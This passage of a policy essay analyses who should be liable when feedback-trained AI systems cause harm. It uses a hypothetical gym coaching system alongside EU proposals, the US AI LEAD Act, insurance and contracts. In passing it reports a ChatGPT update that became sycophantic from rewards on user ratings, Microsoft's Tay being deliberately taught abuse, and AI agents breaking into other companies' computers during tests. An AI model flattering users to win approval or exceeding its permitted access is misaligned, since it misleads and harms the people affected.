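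The claim most like the gym case would be that OpenAI made ChatGPT dangerously agreeable by training it on users' approval. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update could support such a claim, since the company concluded that rewarding the model for good user ratings had probably made it more sycophantic.

But a plaintiff has to connect the harm to a version that the person used. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing that update, so the reward it introduced cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case has to rest on earlier versions and other design choices. People who talked to ChatGPT for months may have used several versions, and the faulty one for only a few days. To show that learning from feedback caused the harm, their lawyers would need OpenAI's records of which version produced each reply and which rewards were used to train that version.

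## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users

A lawsuit settles who pays only after someone has been hurt. Lawmakers can also divide responsibility in advance, and companies can do so in their contracts. This gives the people who run a learning loop a reason to prevent harm.

### Four ways to choose who pays

Proposals differ mainly in whether they assign responsibility according to who controls the updates, who profits from the system, who can best prevent the harm or who can best insure against it. In the case of the gym system that learned to set dangerous weights, the developer controlled the updates because it ran the nightly retraining, and both the developer and the gym chain profited. The chain might be best able to insure against the harm, since it probably already has a policy for injuries on its premises.

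Who has to compensate injured members can affect whether the injuries are prevented. Suppose the developer could prevent two injuries a year, each requiring €25,000 in compensation, by limiting how fast the weights rise, at a cost of €2,000. The chain could prevent the same injuries by having trainers check every routine, at a cost of €60,000. If the developer has to pay the compensation, it will add the limit. If the chain has to pay, the €50,000 in compensation will cost it less than the checks, so the injuries will continue unless it can get the developer to add the limit.

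Profit alone is the weakest basis for assigning responsibility, because a company can profit from a system it has no power to change. Control is a better basis, but people can control an update without knowing enough to foresee its effects.

### A trainer's share

In a resolution on robots, the European Parliament (2017) proposed dividing liability according to the instructions each party gave and the robot's autonomy. The trainer's responsibility would increase with the length of the training.

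Tying a trainer's responsibility to the length of training might suit a robot that one company trains for a year and then sells, but it works badly for a learning loop. Length of training is a poor measure of influence, since a single update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. It is also unclear who the trainer is. The gym's members supplied ratings for eight months, but the developer decided to use them as rewards.

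The resolution also distinguishes between skills a robot gets from training and skills that come from its own ability to learn. A learning loop combines the two. The gym system learned on its own that harder sessions earned better ratings, but this mattered only because the developer had rewarded good ratings.

### Frontend and backend operators

Three years later, members of the European Parliament turned their attention from trainers to operators. Their resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, contains a complete draft law.

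The draft defines two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, like the gym chain, has some control over the system's risks and also benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The backend operator may have more control than the frontend operator, for example because it supplies continuous updates.

Operators of systems officially listed as high-risk would be strictly liable. They could avoid liability only by showing that an event outside anyone's control had caused the harm, not by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Compensation would be limited to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. If a single operation of the system injured five people and each lost €1 million, they would share the €2 million and receive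 €400,000 each.

As under the Product Liability Directive, any one operator could have to pay the full amount. The operators would then divide it according to their degree of control. Suppose a separate data company ran the gym system's retraining and a court found that it had 80% of the control. A chain that had paid a €10,000 award could recover €8,000 from the data company. But the draft doesn't explain how to measure control, and the parties would probably disagree, because the data company produced every update but the chain could have switched the system off. If the backend operator was also the manufacturer, as in the original gym case, product liability law would apply to it instead.

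For systems not on the list, courts would presume that the operator was at fault. To rebut this, the operator could show that it had chosen a suitable system, started it up properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The last condition is awkward for systems that learn, because a chain that distrusted a new version and kept the one it had tested could lose this defence, while a chain that installed the harmful update could keep it.

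### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Parliament could only ask for a law, because proposing one is the Commission's job. In 2022 the Commission proposed the more modest AI Liability Directive, which included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance. It would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

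The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). When the Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that nobody expected an agreement soon.

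The division did not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, argued that AI companies should face the same liability as the manufacturer of a phone charger that explodes. The new Product Liability Directive will largely apply that standard to injuries, but not to privacy breaches or discrimination. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have made some of those claims easier to prove, but victims would still have needed to show that someone was at fault.

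Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover testing and development. This would fill a gap, because an AI agent can break into another company's computers during a test, before any product is on the market. Jahangir notes that recent such incidents have intensified the European debate.

Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told an interviewer that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the victims. But Kokalari's side has the stronger practical position for now, because the Commission has no new proposal and national governments did not support the old one.

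### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would put most of the liability on developers. A developer would be liable for careless design or warnings, and strictly liable for harm from an AI system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill treats AI systems as products and covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm.

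An operator would be liable as a developer if it deliberately misused the system or substantially modified it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Otherwise, a court would drop the operator from the case if the developer was taking part in it and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the operator could have to pay in its place. Operators would therefore have a reason to choose financially sound developers.

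The bill is less clear about learning. Strict liability depends on a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and the gym system was safe when the chain received it. The chain wouldn't be liable for the nightly changes either, because a substantial modification has to be deliberate. A developer could argue that nobody is strictly liable for a fault the system learned later.

The injured member could reply that each nightly release might count as a new distribution. She could also argue, as in the EU, that the missing limit on the weights was a defect from the start, because the bill's definition of design includes training and unexpected behaviour. Congress could remove the doubt by making developers liable for as long as they control the updates, as the EU directive does.

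Another objection is that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes this as a possible problem of fairness and due process.

PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page shows no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. Durbin is leaving the Senate, so a new version would need another Democratic sponsor.

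The same deadline applies to two newer federal proposals. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), introduced in February, divides liability between developers and operators much as the AI LEAD Act does.

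Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what AI laws they will pursue, and states may act sooner, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senator Hawley's support puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

### Risky agents without intentions

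In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions. Because many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, a company could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and holding the people and companies that design and use it responsible for the risks.

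If a human trainer had known about the gym member's back injury and still assigned her 65 kg, the trainer would probably have been negligent, and the chain would have been liable as the employer. On this approach, the chain shouldn't be less liable because it used software instead.

An employer can question a trainer and correct a bad habit, but the chain could not see what the system had learned overnight. The developer could see this, so it should bear some of the responsibility, though the comparison with employment doesn't determine how much.

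### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, similar to car insurance, with a fund to pay for harm that no policy covered. Companies that contributed to the fund might have their liability limited. The Parliament also asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

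The European Parliament's 2020 scheme would require both frontend and backend operators of high-risk systems to have insurance. The Parliament opposed an EU fund paid for with public money but encouraged member countries to set up temporary funds for exceptional cases, such as a disaster whose damage far exceeded the compensation limits.

Insurers set prices from past claims, and the Parliament acknowledged that AI systems had little claims history. Learning makes pricing harder because last year's claims concern versions no longer in use. Shared updates also make it harder. Suppose an insurer covers 200 gyms, each with a 1% chance of a €25,000 claim in a year. That averages two claims a year, costing €50,000 in total. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of more than six claims in a year is below 1%.

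But if all 200 gyms use the same model weights, one bad update could injure someone at every gym. If the chance of this were 1% a year, the average yearly cost would still be €50,000, but the insurer would have to pay €5 million in a year when it happened. The insurer would need much larger reserves, or could require the developer to release updates to a few gyms first.

Insurance can reduce the incentive to be careful, because someone else pays for mistakes. Insurers can counter this by charging more after claims and making the customer pay the first part of each loss. A compensation fund with a flat fee has no such protection, since careful and careless developers pay the same.

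### Ordinary raters

The main proposals place little liability on people who only rate a system. Under the Parliament's 2020 scheme, users who were not operators could be liable only if they contributed to the risk intentionally or through gross negligence. The AI LEAD Act counts people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, but would generally make them liable only for deliberate misuse or unauthorised modification.

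There are good reasons not to hold users liable for the effects of their feedback. A gym member who gives a hard session five stars is honestly reporting that she enjoyed it. She doesn't decide how the rating becomes a reward, and she can't see anyone else's ratings. If 40,000 ratings contributed equally to a €25,000 injury, each would account for about 63 cents, far less than the cost of making a claim. The threat of liability would also discourage people from reporting faults.

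The Parliament's definition of a frontend operator could accidentally include a member who submits ratings, because her ratings give her some influence over the system and she benefits from its coaching. If a court read the definition this way, an injured member could lose her claim, since the draft's definition of an "affected person" excludes operators. A future law should state that giving ordinary feedback doesn't make a user an operator.

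### People who teach bad lessons on purpose

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Some users set out to make it post racist and abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack but accepted full responsibility for the company's failure to foresee it.

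People who deliberately teach a system to do harm deserve blame, and there is a strong case for making them liable too. For systems that are not high-risk, the Parliament's 2020 scheme makes the operator pay for harm caused by an outsider who changed how the system works, if that person can't be traced or has no money. This rule is defensible even when the operator is small, because the injured person had even less chance of preventing the attack. The developer should also bear part of the cost if it left the loop open to strangers, because this kind of attack has been easy to foresee since Tay.

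### Professionals whose corrections train the system

Suppose the gym chain employs physiotherapists who correct the system's routines, and the developer trains the system on their corrections. The therapists know more than ordinary members, and the developer may give their corrections more weight. But under the 2017 principle, the therapist who spent the most time correcting the system could bear the most responsibility, even if their corrections made it safer.

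A therapist might also raise the weight for a former athlete whose injury has healed, and the system might learn to raise it for anyone with an old injury. The therapist should be responsible for that athlete's care. It would be unfair to hold the therapist responsible for other members too, unless the therapist knew that corrections trained the system and had the time and instructions to make suitable ones.

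The developer could provide separate buttons for changing one routine and for proposing a general lesson. A second therapist could review the general lessons before the developer used them for training. The chain would normally be responsible for mistakes its employees made in this work, and the developer would be responsible for how it used their corrections.

### What a contract can settle

Developers and operators can settle many of these matters by contract, without a new law. The gym chain's contract could require learning to stay off until a named manager turns it on, and specify whose feedback the developer may use. It could also require two weeks' notice of each update, along with test results covering members who have old injuries.

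The developer cannot give advance notice of every update when the system changes every night. The contract could instead set limits, such as a 5% rise in the average weight for any age group, and require the developer to give notice and get the chain's consent before the system exceeds them. The developer would have to make the loop stop automatically at the limit, because monthly checks could leave members at risk for weeks.

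The chain might also want the right to stay on a fixed version for six months. This would give it time to test new versions, but the developer would have to support several at once, and an old version might have a dangerous fault. The contract should therefore make an exception for urgent safety fixes. If the chain refused one, it should bear the cost of any harm the fix would have prevented.

CERRE recommends clear rules on when companies should notify each other of modifications, and suggests that the EU's AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms. These could help small operators, which often have to accept a supplier's terms. A supplier and an operator can agree by contract who does the work and who bears the cost, but they can't change who counts as the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act.

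### How contracts push losses onto customers

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for a loss. If the developer agreed to indemnify the chain for injuries caused by learned changes, the chain could recover what it paid to the injured member. The promise would be worthless if the developer went bankrupt without insurance, so the chain should ask for proof of coverage.

A developer with more bargaining power may instead limit its own liability. Suppose the chain has paid the member €25,000 and a court would assign 70% of that to the developer. The chain could normally recover €17,500. If a valid contract term limits the developer's liability to one year's fees of €6,000, the chain recovers only that amount and bears €19,000 instead of €7,500. The developer also has less reason to prevent further injuries.

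The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, both in contracts between developers and operators and in terms for users. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the EU needed rules against clauses that exclude liability, including clauses in contracts between businesses.

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses from giving their login details to an AI agent, according to ActuIA. The bank has a reasonable argument, since it neither chose nor controls the agent. A European customer in the same position couldn't recover the money under the Product Liability Directive and would have to rely on other laws or the agent company's terms.

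### Risk roles inside the developer

A contract can make a developer responsible without making any particular person there do the work. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this for companies whose models pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign four responsibilities, which a smaller developer could adapt to a learning loop:

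- **Risk ownership:** The head of product could be responsible for the risks of each update and for dealing with any harm.
- **Support and monitoring:** A risk officer who doesn't depend on the release for a bonus could check the tests and track incidents.
- **Assurance:** An auditor could examine whether these checks work, and report to the board.
- **Oversight:** A board committee could supervise the whole arrangement and question the head of product.

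The Code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who can't rerun an old checkpoint, for example, has to rely on the product team's account of what changed. The officer should also be able to delay a release.

### Four proposals applied to the gym

The table assumes that each proposal is law where the injured member lives and that the developer still runs the nightly retraining. Lawmakers could combine some of the proposals, for example by making the developer liable and requiring it to have insurance.

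| Proposal | Who pays | Who has reason to prevent the harm | Strongest objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 scheme, with the gym system not listed as high-risk | The chain, unless it proves it took proper care, and the developer under product liability law | Both | The chain is presumed at fault for changes it could not see | It can defend itself by showing that it chose, monitored and updated the system properly |
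| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or the chain if the developer cannot pay | Mainly the developer | The system was safe when the developer supplied it | It had no limit on what it could learn, which was already a design fault |
| Ayres and Balkin's approach | The chain, the developer or both, if the routine fell below the standard expected of a careful trainer | Both | The chain cannot supervise software as it would an employee | It can have staff check risky routines, and can refuse a system that has no limits |
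| Compulsory insurance with a fund | The insurer, or the fund if there is no cover | The insurer, and the companies if their premiums depend on their safety record | Companies may take less care when someone else pays | Insurers can charge careless companies more and refuse cover for untested updates |
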